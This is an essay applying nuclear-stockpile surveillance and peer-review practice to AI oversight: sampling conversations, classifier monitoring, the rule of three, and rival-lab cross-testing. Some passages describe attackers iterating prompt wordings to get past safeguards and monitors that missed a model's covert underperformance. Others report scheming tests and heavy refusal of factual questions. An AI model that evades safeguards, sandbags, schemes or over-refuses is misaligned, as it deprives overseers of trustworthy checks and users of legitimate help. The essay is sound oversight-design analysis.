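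Large margins do not remove the need for sampling. The Sandia paper distinguishes parts that drift slowly toward a limit from parts that don't work at all. If the margin is large and the drift is measurable, testing five units may be enough to show with 90% confidence that fewer than 2% are past the limit. But measurements of working parts don't show how many others are dead, and it takes about 50 units to show that fewer than 2% are dead, even at 60% confidence. In the systems the paper discusses, dead parts have been by far the more common problem.

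### What surveillance found, and when it fell behind

GAO's *Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program* (1996) gives the fullest public count. Between 1958 and 1996, the program tested about 14,000 weapons and recorded about 2,400 findings. Of these, 370 lowered a weapon's official reliability or led to some action, and 118 led to retrofits or major design changes, roughly one for every 120 weapons tested.

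*Stockpile surveillance* (Johnson, Keller and colleagues, 1996), a joint history by the three laboratories, reports that problems were found through underground nuclear tests, research and routine stockpile management as well as through surveillance. Every weapon type expected to remain in service in 2000 had had problems.

*Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (2024) puts the historical rate of defects at less than 1% per quarter century. It warns against concluding from this rate that the weapons will last more than two thousand years, because that assumes the future will resemble the past. Small changes may build up unnoticed and then cause a sudden failure.

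Sampling can give early warning only if the tests take place, and the government's auditors repeatedly found that planned tests had not. From 1992 to 1995, the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, had only three of its 12 planned flight tests, mainly because the Pantex plant lacked an approved safety study for taking it apart. Three tests have a 90% chance of revealing a defect only if it affects more than half of the warheads. Officials told GAO they were not worried about the W88's reliability because they had plenty of data from newly built warheads. But those data could not show how storage affects a warhead. Officials also said the backlog in testing nuclear components had reduced their confidence, but they could not say by how much.

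Ten years later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit on Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2006) found laboratory tests late for seven of the nine weapon types and flight tests late for six. The W62, a land-based missile warhead, had undergone 13 of its 36 planned laboratory tests. The causes included safety studies, poor work by a contractor and a security scare over removable computer disks that stopped classified work across the department. An earlier audit had found that staff sometimes took more than 300 working days to confirm that an anomaly needed investigating, against a department limit of 45.

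In 2012 the National Research Council was still "gravely concerned", finding that recent surveillance had not supplied the amounts and kinds of data needed for future assessments of ageing. The government had by then promised more money. NNSA later reported that in fiscal year 2023 it tested every weapon type and exceeded its targets for several components. After the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Universal Change Control Process* (2023), NNSA also acted to ensure that its staff document every change to the cost, scope or schedule of surveillance tests.

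The laboratory directors signed their annual letters throughout the testing backlogs of the early 2000s. They had other evidence and may have been right that the weapons were sound. But an outsider who read only their conclusion would not have known that one source of evidence had shrunk. Outsiders learned this from auditors who counted the tests and published the totals.

### Why the sample has to be of inputs

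Warheads of the same type differ because workers built them on different days and stored them in different places, whereas copies of a model contain the same numbers. Uses of a model differ in the input, which is everything the user types, uploads or connects to the model, and in some randomness in how the model picks its words. A developer therefore has to sample conversations to estimate how often a model gives dangerous help.

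Dangerous conversations are likely to be far rarer than warhead defects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 100 million conversations with a model in a month and 100 of them involve a serious attempt to build a weapon. Reviewers who read 10,000 conversations at random have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 100. They would have to read 2.3 million to have a 90% chance.

Developers therefore use classifiers to choose which conversations to review. Suppose a classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Reviewers then face about 100,000 alarms, of which 95 are real. The five conversations that the classifier missed raise no alarm, so reviewers cannot detect them by counting alarms.

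Reviewers could look for such misses by reading some of the conversations that the classifier let through. But if they read 3,000 and find none, the classifier could still have missed as many as 100,000 out of 100 million.

### The rule of three

That last estimate comes from a shortcut called the rule of three. If a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

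The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. Raboin writes that the weapons laboratories calculate reliability at only 50% confidence, which replaces the 3 with about 0.7. At 50% confidence, 693 tests without a failure support the claim that a part fails at most once in 1,000 uses. At 95% confidence, the same tests support only a claim of at most one failure in 230 uses. For the nuclear explosive itself, which has had too few tests for this calculation, Raboin writes that the laboratories simply assert a reliability of 1.0.

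Suppose testers send a model 300 prompts that ask for dangerous help, and its safeguards stop all of them. The failure rate is then below about 1%. This is a respectable result, but it still allows up to 10,000 failures in every million such requests. The trial of Anthropic's nuclear classifier produced no false alarms, but the same rule shows how little that proved. If the trial had 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, so the false alarm rate could have been almost 4%, or up to 37,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

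Even these limits hold only if the trials are independent and representative of real use. Test prompts are often not independent. If somebody wrote 10 basic prompts and a program produced 30 variations of each, the 300 trials may provide little more information than 10 independent ones, which would raise the limit from 1% to about 26%.

A representative sample is harder to get for a model than for stored weapons, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately, while a weapon's defects don't change in response to inspection. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 300 random wordings has a 3% chance of including such a wording, but an attacker can use software to try 10,000, which gives a 63% chance of finding one. Real attackers will usually do better, since they learn from each refusal. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse and share it,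 and the safeguards will fail on nearly 100% of their requests until the developer notices.

Evaluators can still use the rule if they sample attackers instead of prompts. If 30 skilled people each spend a week attacking the safeguards separately and all of them fail, the share of similar people who would succeed in a week is below about 10%. This sounds weaker than a bound of 1% of prompts, but it is closer to what an outsider wants to know. It still does not cover a government team with a year to work.

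### Safeguards that rarely have to act

The Sandia paper is about one-shot items, such as airbags and fire suppression systems, which sit unused for years and then have to work once. Their faults stay hidden until somebody tests them. Faults in a filter meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons can also stay hidden, even though the filter runs constantly, because almost every conversation looks the same whether it is on or off.

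Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for eleven months on its contractor platforms, and about 133 million chats went through in that time. Reading a random sample of those chats would probably not have exposed the fault, because nearly all of them were presumably harmless. But a single deliberately dangerous test prompt would have exposed it, because the filters were off for the whole platform. Scheduling such a prompt each day on every platform would have exposed the fault within a day.

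Counting alarms might have worked as well. If the filters normally raise even one false alarm per million chats, 133 million chats should have produced about 133. Zero would have been almost impossible unless the filters were off. An absence of alarms is good news only if people know how many alarms a working system produces.

Planted prompts can also measure how much a working monitor misses. Anthropic's red teamers sent such prompts to the nuclear classifier by accident. A developer could do this routinely, using people who have not seen the classifier's instructions, and publish how many prompts were sent and how many were caught.

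Other published evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed its model's covert underperformance on safety research. After reviewing examples withheld from the public, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Both cases concern misbehavior by a model rather than misuse by its users, so they provide little evidence about weapons filters. But they are a reason not to assume that a monitor works just because a developer has one.

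Incident reports can catch what filters and reviewers miss, because they start from a harm or a near miss. However, somebody has to notice the incident and choose to report it, and someone who gets help with a weapon will not report it. The Sandia paper warns that a history of few defects may mean a reliable system or an inadequate test program. Similarly, a short list of incidents may mean that there were few incidents or that most were not noticed or reported.

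Monitoring can therefore disprove a claim that nobody gets serious help from a model, but it can't prove it. It also works only where the developer can see the conversations. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or somebody steals them, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it.

### Totals that a developer could publish

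Auditors have published a good deal about weapons surveillance without revealing how any weapon works. Developers and agencies could release similar totals about models:

| Published about weapons | Counterpart for a model | What readers could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 weapons tested | Conversations reviewed, with random and flagged ones counted separately | How common a problem could be without anyone having seen it |
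| 2,400 findings, 370 of them actionable | Alarms raised and alarms confirmed | Whether reviewers are swamped by false alarms |
| 13 of 36 planned tests done on the W62 | Share of traffic on which each filter ran, by platform | Whether part of the system was unprotected |
| More than 300 working days to confirm an anomaly, against a limit of 45 | Typical and longest time from alarm to decision | How long an attacker could carry on |

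A fifth figure, the share of planted prompts caught, has no exact counterpart in the weapons reports. It would be the most informative of the five if the developer also published the number of prompts and said who wrote them.

None of these totals contains a threat scenario, a question or an answer, but they could still help an attacker if they were too detailed or too recent. A catch rate for each stage of weapons work would show which stages are least protected, so the developer should give one figure for each broad danger. Attackers could also exploit news that a filter is currently off, so a developer might publish each quarter's figures three months late, after fixing any gap. NNSA already divides its stockpile plan similarly, into a public document and a classified annex.

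Weapons surveillance can tolerate much longer delays than model monitoring. In 1996, Energy Department officials thought they could generally suspend tests of long-lived nuclear components for three years before the loss of confidence became a concern. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can spread in an afternoon, so whoever holds the secret figures would need to check them daily, even if the public sees them only quarterly.

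## Review by a rival laboratory

People who hold secret figures can misread them, and outsiders cannot correct the mistake. The US weapons program guards against such mistakes by having experts from one nuclear design laboratory check the work of the other.

### Why the United States kept two design laboratories

Livermore opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory to Los Alamos. During the Cold War the government routinely had the two compete to design the same warhead, each supported by its own branch of Sandia. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally then than they do now, mainly because they could test a design by exploding it.

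Since 1992, Los Alamos and Livermore have had to rely much more on each other. No computer model of a nuclear explosive is perfect, so it helps that the two laboratories use different codes and different physics. They even use different equations of state for plutonium, the formulas for how the metal responds to pressure and heat. When their teams start from different assumptions and get similar results, both trust the results more. They look for the reason when results differ, which has settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium. The National Academies recommended that both laboratories keep independent design teams with different methods so that they can continue to check each other's work.

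Sandia has no such counterpart in the United States, but it needs one less because it can still test most of what it builds.

### Interlaboratory peer review

In interlaboratory peer review, experts from one laboratory examine a specific part of another's work, such as a calculation, a component or a plan to refurbish a warhead. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 technical reviews a year. About half are internal, and the rest include people from the other laboratories or from outside the weapons program. For a refurbishment, NNSA requires a review team from the design laboratory that is not doing the work. The Defense Department joins the team where necessary. The reviewers see the design team's work and, on questions about the nuclear explosive, can compare it with simulations from their own codes.

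The most thorough review took place in 1996 and 1997, when two separate teams reassessed the W76, a submarine missile warhead. Each team studied the design, the test history and the surveillance record, and judged whether the warhead still met its military requirements. The laboratories never repeated the exercise, replacing it with smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome.

Some of the best contributions came from people who were not rivals. Sandia's own reviewers missed a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes as a result. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered, until somebody with a background in nuclear fuel suggested a better way to study it, which both laboratories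 adopted. These cases suggest that a different background can matter more in a reviewer than a competitive motive. The National Academies thought that explosive tests would have exposed few, if any, of the problems that the laboratories cited as successes of peer review.

Reviewers normally give their criticism to the people responsible for the work, who may not act on it. In one case, an internal review found that a component was deteriorating, but the results were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a complete repair. In other cases, the Air Force or Navy declined a recommended fix, perhaps because of the cost. Except for major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, whom to include or what to do about the findings.

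### The red team

Section 2525 of title 50 of the US Code requires each laboratory director to use a red team to challenge the annual assessments. Each team's members come from all three laboratories. When GAO reviewed the annual assessment in 2007, some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent, and the teams could interview employees without telling management first. At Los Alamos, according to Shalles, team members also read the draft reports and attend the director's briefings.

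However, red teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or gather data. Their job was to question the people responsible for the technical information and make recommendations to the director. A red team can therefore notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, or that somebody has overlooked a possible failure. It would have much more trouble finding a mistake in a simulation that everyone at the laboratory trusts.

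The red team reports to the director. In 2007, Los Alamos shared its team's findings only with the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely among their staff. The director must summarize the findings in the annual letter, which officials must pass on unchanged. Congress therefore learns of the red team's criticism through a summary written by the director of the laboratory being criticized.

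### A second assessment with different codes

The Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process goes further because the reviewers do their own calculations. The directors of the two design laboratories and NNSA started it in 2008, and Congress later authorized and funded it. Each director specifies questions about the safety, reliability and effectiveness of the weapons their laboratory is responsible for. A team at the other laboratory then assesses each weapon with its own models and simulates how the weapon would perform against its requirements. The two sides share their methods and results in full.

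Four Livermore teams assess the Los Alamos weapons. On the schedule Shalles describes, they give a preliminary report to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and to the deputy director for weapons in July, and they brief the director in August. The early report gives the staff time to correct misunderstandings, but also time to talk the reviewers out of a valid objection. The teams deliver their written reports in December, but the director must sign the annual letter by 30 September and therefore relies on the briefing and the preliminary findings.

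The reviewers report directly to the director who asked for the assessment, and the design team sends the director its response. The law requires the letter to summarize the findings of the outside teams and the red team. No funding depends on the result. Some current and former directors told the National Academies that the process succeeds largely because it has no winner or loser.

The Reliable Replacement Warhead study, a design competition in the 2000s, shows the risk of rival review when one laboratory will win. Each laboratory's team criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by the potential customers, NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism substantially improved both designs, but it also left resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. The National Academies recommended that in future competitions, the scientists criticize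 each other's work and answer the criticism before anyone presents results to the customer.

### Where the reviews are weak

Los Alamos and Livermore can disagree about how to interpret the old nuclear tests, but they depend on the same archive. If those tests never exposed some effect of ageing, both laboratories may miss it. Their codes may also become more alike, because the Energy Department has encouraged the laboratories to cooperate and share codes, and many staff have moved from one to the other. Sharing a good code saves money and spreads improvements, but any mistakes in it then affect both laboratories. Some observers feared that these ties would compromise the laboratories' independence, and the National Academies advised the directors to watch who sat on review panels.

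Few people know enough to do this work. In 2015 the National Academies expected that within about a decade, the laboratories would have nobody left with hands-on experience of both designing and explosively testing a nuclear weapon. Retirees help fill the gap on the red teams and on the panel that advises the commander of US Strategic Command. That panel has a separate route for dissent because it points out in its own report where it disagrees with the laboratories or NNSA. But many of its members once worked at those laboratories and may share their habits of thought.

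Money can influence what reviewers and directors report, because a laboratory that finds a problem may get the contract to solve it. According to GAO, NNSA instructed the laboratories not to use their annual reports to advocate for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies, presumably because it saw a temptation to do so.

The National Academies nevertheless judged peer review at the three laboratories to be mostly "healthy and robust". Its committee members knew the work well, so their judgment deserves some weight. But the laboratories supplied the success stories, and the study did not estimate how often reviewers approved something that later proved wrong.

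### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

AI developers have tried something similar once, on a small scale and without secret data. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, and newer ones have long since replaced them. OpenAI's testers used Claude's public API, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

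OpenAI's results were mixed:

- In one test, the testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to make the model reveal it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores.
- Claude was generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals.
- On hard factual questions, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements.
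- In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it could not.

According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found none of the models seriously misaligned and judged o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. It found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers cautioning that the science of alignment evaluations was "new and far from mature".

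The exchange exposed two problems that any second team would face. In one jailbreak test, the automated grader made mistakes, and once OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3. In another, OpenAI replayed conversations that human attackers had developed against particular models. Claude did well, but an attack tuned to one model may miss the weak points of another. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against sweeping conclusions. A rival's tests are new to the model, which is useful, but the rival may have designed them to catch its own models' faults.

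The companies published far more about their reviews than the weapons laboratories do about theirs, including results that embarrassed the companies. But they tested how models tend to behave, and OpenAI did not try to estimate the likelihood of real harm. Neither company's results could show whether a model would help someone past a classified step in building a weapon.

Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterward in a dispute over terms of use. The dispute may have been unrelated to the tests, but it shows that a reviewer can lose access that depends on a competitor's goodwill.

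In 2026 the two companies discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the draft covered only models already on sale, and each company promised not to keep the other's data. Tests on those terms would have come too late to affect the decision to release a model. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reports that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them for unknown reasons.

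Governments have come closer to joint review before release. In late 2024 the US and British AI safety institutes both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published joint reports. Their tests were largely complementary, so they covered more than if both teams had answered the same question separately, but they provided less of a check on either team.

### What rival developers lack

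Los Alamos and Livermore compete, but they work for the same government, which owns their secrets and can order them to share. AI developers have no common owner. Ehsan points out that when a company lets a rival probe its model, the rival learns where the model's safeguards fail. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", but a developer's lawyers may reasonably conclude that it would harm their company immediately while the benefit would be spread over everyone else.

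A developer's verdict on a competitor is also hard to interpret. The reviewer may exaggerate a fault to win customers, or the two companies may go easy on each other because each knows its own model is next. Ehsan warns that mutual certification could make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market while doing little to make models safer. When the companies publish the tests, as they did in 2025, others can look for either bias. If the tests are secret, outsiders see only that one company with an interest in the result has approved another.

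Security clearance is a more basic obstacle. Anthropic receives only high-level metrics from NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude. OpenAI could not check NNSA's verdict on Claude unless the government gave cleared OpenAI staff access to the test. The government has little reason to give nuclear secrets to a second company when its own laboratories already have them.

Developers also have no law ensuring that dissent reaches anyone beyond the people it embarrasses. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relayed a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what outside evaluators published, citing the protection of trade secrets. Protecting such secrets is legitimate, but a company that can cut material from a report can also remove a warning.

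A written warning creates a legal risk too. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A company can keep such a warning off file by avoiding the review, so the legal risk may deter the companies that most need one. Laboratory directors cannot avoid review, because the law requires every director to use a red team and report what it found. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary.

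An industry body might solve some of these problems. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, it would support independent testing before release and accredit auditors, but the planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Such a body could standardize how testers prompt a model and grade its answers. But it would need clearances to review a classified test, and its founders would be among the companies it reviewed.

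### Two teams that do not compare notes

A workable version of rival review would therefore use two government teams with security clearance. For nuclear weapons, they could come from Los Alamos and Livermore, which already assess each other's warheads. For hacking, the NSA could supply one team and Britain the other, if the two governments agreed to share what was needed. Britain already takes part in US warhead reviews, so such sharing is possible. The Commerce Department's testing center could also supply the second team, but the White House has reportedly asked the center's staff to report to it informally, so the center and the NSA team might face pressure from the same officials.

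The review could run as follows:

1. An office that belongs to neither team writes the question and sets the threshold. For example, it might ask whether the model gives serious help with any essential step in building a nuclear weapon. It also records the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force and the time allowed.
2. Both teams receive the same model. Each writes its own test questions and uses its own tools to draw out what the model can do. The teams do not communicate.
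3. Each team gives the office a signed verdict of "yes", "no" or "could not determine", along with its scores and main doubts.
4. The office opens both verdicts at the same time. The teams then share everything and look for the reasons for any difference. They may change their minds, but the original verdicts stay on file.
5. The office publishes whether the original verdicts agreed. It sends any disagreement, in each team's own words, to the congressional committees cleared to read it.

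The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. The National Academies wanted scientists to discuss criticism before it reached the customer, which is fair to the people criticized and catches mistakes. But teams that talk too early can settle on a shared answer before anyone has recorded a disagreement. If they sign first, the disagreement stays on record, and they can still correct errors when they talk afterward.

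Two teams will also share fewer mistakes if they work from different ideas of the danger. If both start from the same official list of hard steps and the list omits one, both can pass a dangerous model. The office should give both teams the question and let each draw up its own list. At least one team should include people from another field, since outsiders found some of the mistakes that weapons experts had missed.

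### How much one published word can show

The word "agreed" does not reveal whether both teams passed the model or both failed it. Its value depends on what else the public knows. The invented reviewers from the earlier example, who pass 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, show how much. Suppose two such teams independently review 1,000 models, of which 800 are safe, and always reach a definite verdict:

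| Original verdicts | Models | Safe models among them | Chance that such a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 740 | 722 | 98% |
| One passes, one fails | 160 | 76 | 48% |
| Both fail | 100 | 2 | 2% |

If the office publishes only "agreed", a reader's belief that the model is safe should rise from 80% to about 86%, because the word covers both the first row and the last. If an agency has also announced that one of the teams passed the model, "agreed" raises that belief to 98% and "disagreed" lowers it to 48%. The word is therefore most useful as a check on an official pass. It reveals no score, question or threat scenario, though news of a disagreement might encourage attackers to try that model. The office could withhold that news until the developer has fixed the problem, provided Congress is told immediately.

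Officials should not average the scores when the two teams disagree. If one team gets a model to complete a dangerous step and the other does not, the first team has probably prompted it better. A cautious rule would let a model pass only if both teams pass it. In the example, this would reduce the number of unsafe models that pass from 60 to 18, but increase the number of safe models held back from 40 to 78. Developers could reasonably complain about the delays, so the teams would need to resolve disagreements quickly.

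The public could also watch how often the teams disagree. In the example they disagree on 16% of models, so the chance that they would agree on 30 models in a row is about 0.5%. A long run of agreement would mean either that the teams were much better than assumed or that they were not independent. Outsiders could not tell which, but Congress could ask the office to plant a few models known to be dangerous. If each team missed 30% of those, independent teams would both miss about 9%, and a much higher figure would show that the teams tend to miss the same models.

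Two teams can estimate how many ways around a model's safeguards they both missed, which one team cannot do alone, by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so it probably found about half of all that exist, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about five that neither found. The true number is higher if both teams tend to find the same easy ones.

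The practical objection to double review is the time and staff it requires. The double review of the W76 took years, and the laboratories replaced it with a lighter process. AI testers have an easier task in one respect, because a developer can give both teams identical copies of a model to test at the same time. But they need two sets of cleared experts, who are scarce, and each additional person with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. They may also have 30 days or less under Executive Order 14409. An agency could reserve the full procedure for models that score close to the threshold, where a second opinion is most likely to change the verdict, and add a few others at random so that developers cannot predict which models will get only one review.

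## Outside reviewers with access to the secret evidence

Even if two cleared teams reviewed every model, both would work for governments, so people who distrust those governments would gain little from hearing that the teams agreed. The weapons program partly addresses this problem by letting some outside scientists read the secret evidence and report, partly in public, on whether the official conclusion is sound. These reviewers cannot show anyone the evidence either, but they do not build the weapons or sign the annual letters, so they have less to lose by disagreeing.

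### Who the reviewers are and who pays them

The best-known outside reviewers are the members of JASON, which reviewed QMU in 2004. They are mostly academic scientists, they choose their own new members, and they do most of their work in a study each summer. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation organizes the panels for sponsors such as the military, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, according to the Star-Bulletin (2009). The sponsor pays, and even when Congress orders a study, the contract comes from the agency whose work JASON will examine. The newspaper reported that most JASON reports are secret, but the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* puts the unclassified share at about half.

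JASON's members can read secret weapons data, but they depend heavily on what the laboratories show them. In 2019 the laboratories briefly presented their plutonium research plan. JASON thought the plan "seemed sensible" but wrote that a detailed assessment would need more information.

The National Academies, a private institution that advises the government, appoints a new committee for each study. Members are unpaid, and the agency that requests the study usually pays its costs. These committees wrote several of the reviews of stewardship, QMU and peer review described earlier. They publish their reports as books and put any secret material in a separate annex, so readers can follow much of their reasoning.

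The panel that advises the commander of US Strategic Command works for the Defense Department. It has good reason to look for faults, because the commander would have to use the weapons. But it publishes no summary of its yearly findings, so it can reassure only the president and Congress.

### How long plutonium lasts

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon's first stage, or primary. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium, and at some age a pit will no longer leave enough margin for the weapon to work reliably. According to Nuclear Watch (2006), a New Mexico group critical of the weapons program, NNSA had accepted 45 years as that age. NNSA wanted to be able to make 125 new pits a year, and the case for that is much stronger if the old ones will soon be unreliable.

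In early 2004 the group asked Senator Jeff Bingaman for a law requiring an independent review of the laboratories' ageing studies and an unclassified report of the results. He got it passed, which is why the public has a summary. Los Alamos and Livermore had to estimate the lifetimes of the main pit types by September 2006, and JASON reviewed their work. JASON put the minimum lifetime of most types at more than 100 years. Its published text called for more research on how plutonium behaves over a century or more, but it kept a more detailed version of the summary in the secret report.

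NNSA announced the result that November in a press release, *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006). NNSA rightly pointed out that other parts of a weapon age too, so a weapon will not necessarily last as long as its pit. But the finding still weakened one of the agency's main arguments for a large pit factory. JASON had given its sponsor an inconvenient answer, which is better evidence of its independence than anything in its contract.

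The later revisions are harder to interpret. In its report on the 2019 budget, a Senate committee asked for a new assessment of plutonium ageing. NNSA (2020) wrote to the Senate that the request was too broad for one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff had agreed to begin with a short letter report. In that report, JASON wrote that current assessments showed no impending problem. But it warned that the laboratories' codes might not be valid for aged pits, and that the laboratories had given research on ageing too low a priority for a decade. It urged NNSA to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued. JASON put its formal findings in a secret appendix.

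Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that this short letter became part of the justification for NNSA's production plans. The letter supports production as insurance, so it would be a misreading to take the word "expeditiously" to mean that pits were failing.

JASON completed the full study in March 2026. Tests before 2010 had shown no degradation that affected performance, but later tests began to show some effects of ageing. The summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance".

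The public text gives no new estimate of how long pits last. Neither the 2019 letter nor the 2026 summary confirms or withdraws the 100-year figure, and JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon only by fiscal year 2030. Readers need this number most. In 2019, JASON pointed out that some pits would be 80 years old by the time NNSA could make replacements, even in the best case. Readers can't tell from "aging slowly" whether those pits would still be within their safe lifetime. If 100 years is still a safe minimum, they would have at least 20 years left. If the effects found since 2010 have reduced the minimum to, say, 75, they would already be too old by then.

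The history of the 2026 summary also shows that the government controls the release of such a document. JASON marked it unclassified, but its cover restricted distribution to NNSA and its contractors. On 15 July, the government provided a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with both pages of text blacked out. The code on the black boxes is for the Freedom of Information Act exemption covering internal deliberations and legal advice, not the one covering national security secrets. Liang reports that NNSA released the summary on 7 August but has withheld the full report. The two pages are unlikely to have become harmless in three weeks, so officials had probably withheld them by choice. Officials also had a stake in the contents, since Liang thinks the findings may complicate NNSA's case for prioritizing large-scale pit production.

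### What readers could not settle in 2009

In 2009, at the request of a House subcommittee, NNSA asked JASON to study the life extension programs, in which the laboratories refurbish old warheads to keep them in service. The political question was whether refurbishment would be enough or the country would need new designs.

JASON's unclassified *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) is dated 9 September, and NNSA sent it to reporters on 19 November. It reported "no evidence" that accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification. It added that the warheads' lifetimes "could be extended for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence", using methods like those already in use. Arms Control Wonk's *JASON LEP Study* (2009) concluded, "Warhead replacement is dead. Or it should be", and many readers drew the same conclusion.

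NNSA had already added a caveat to the summary's front page, as Inside Defense's *Nuclear Caveat* noted. The agency endorsed JASON's recommendations but cautioned that some findings "convey a different perspective" without the context of the secret report. It did not identify those findings or the missing context, so readers could not tell what to doubt.

In December, Representative Michael Turner asked the three laboratory directors for their views, and he released their replies the following March, as Lugo reported in *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos generally agreed with the findings but thought people had misinterpreted some of them, "especially as presented in the unclassified summary". George Miller of Livermore wrote that, without the fuller secret discussion, the main findings "understate, in my view, the challenges and risks". The directors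 also warned that the available ways of compensating for ageing were "reaching their limits".

The most specific objection came from Sandia's director, Hunter (2010), who complained in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options* that JASON had worded its findings as if they covered the entire warhead when it had really studied the nuclear explosive package. Sandia is responsible for the other parts, and it did not believe the stockpile could last for decades unless modern parts replaced the obsolete ones. A footnote in JASON's summary defines "warhead" to include the associated non-nuclear components, so if Hunter was right about what JASON studied, readers who checked the definition would have been misled even more than those who didn't.

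Readers could tell from the four pages that JASON's confidence was conditional. JASON warned that the surveillance program was "becoming inadequate" and that any strategy was at risk without a more stable program. All three directors agreed with both warnings. Anyone who quoted "for decades" without them left out a large part of the finding.

But JASON discussed each warhead only in the secret report. Readers could not find out how many decades it had in mind or which warhead had the least room for further change, so they could not judge Miller's complaint. The public text was consistent with a dispute only about emphasis, since "for decades" and "reaching their limits" can both be true if the limits are 30 years away, but it was also consistent with one warhead being close to trouble.

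Some outsiders judged the directors by their motives instead. In the Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010), Greg Mello accused them of lobbying for work that would bring in money. The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* also attributed an institutional motive to them, but noted that none of the three had contradicted JASON's main finding. After the directors wrote, the Obama administration requested nearly 10% more for weapons work and adopted a policy that allowed refurbishment, reuse and some replacement of parts. In April 2010 the directors jointly called the risk under this policy acceptable. *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) reports that they repeated their support to lawmakers in July, although 10 former directors had raised concerns.

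The money may have softened the directors' position, or the policy may have given them the flexibility they had wanted for technical reasons. Outsiders could not tell these explanations apart, and publishing the secret report might not have helped much, because NNSA and the directors had read it and still disagreed with the impression that JASON's own summary gave. It would have helped if JASON and the laboratories had agreed in advance on what the public text covered and published any remaining disagreement alongside it.

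### What METR saw at Anthropic

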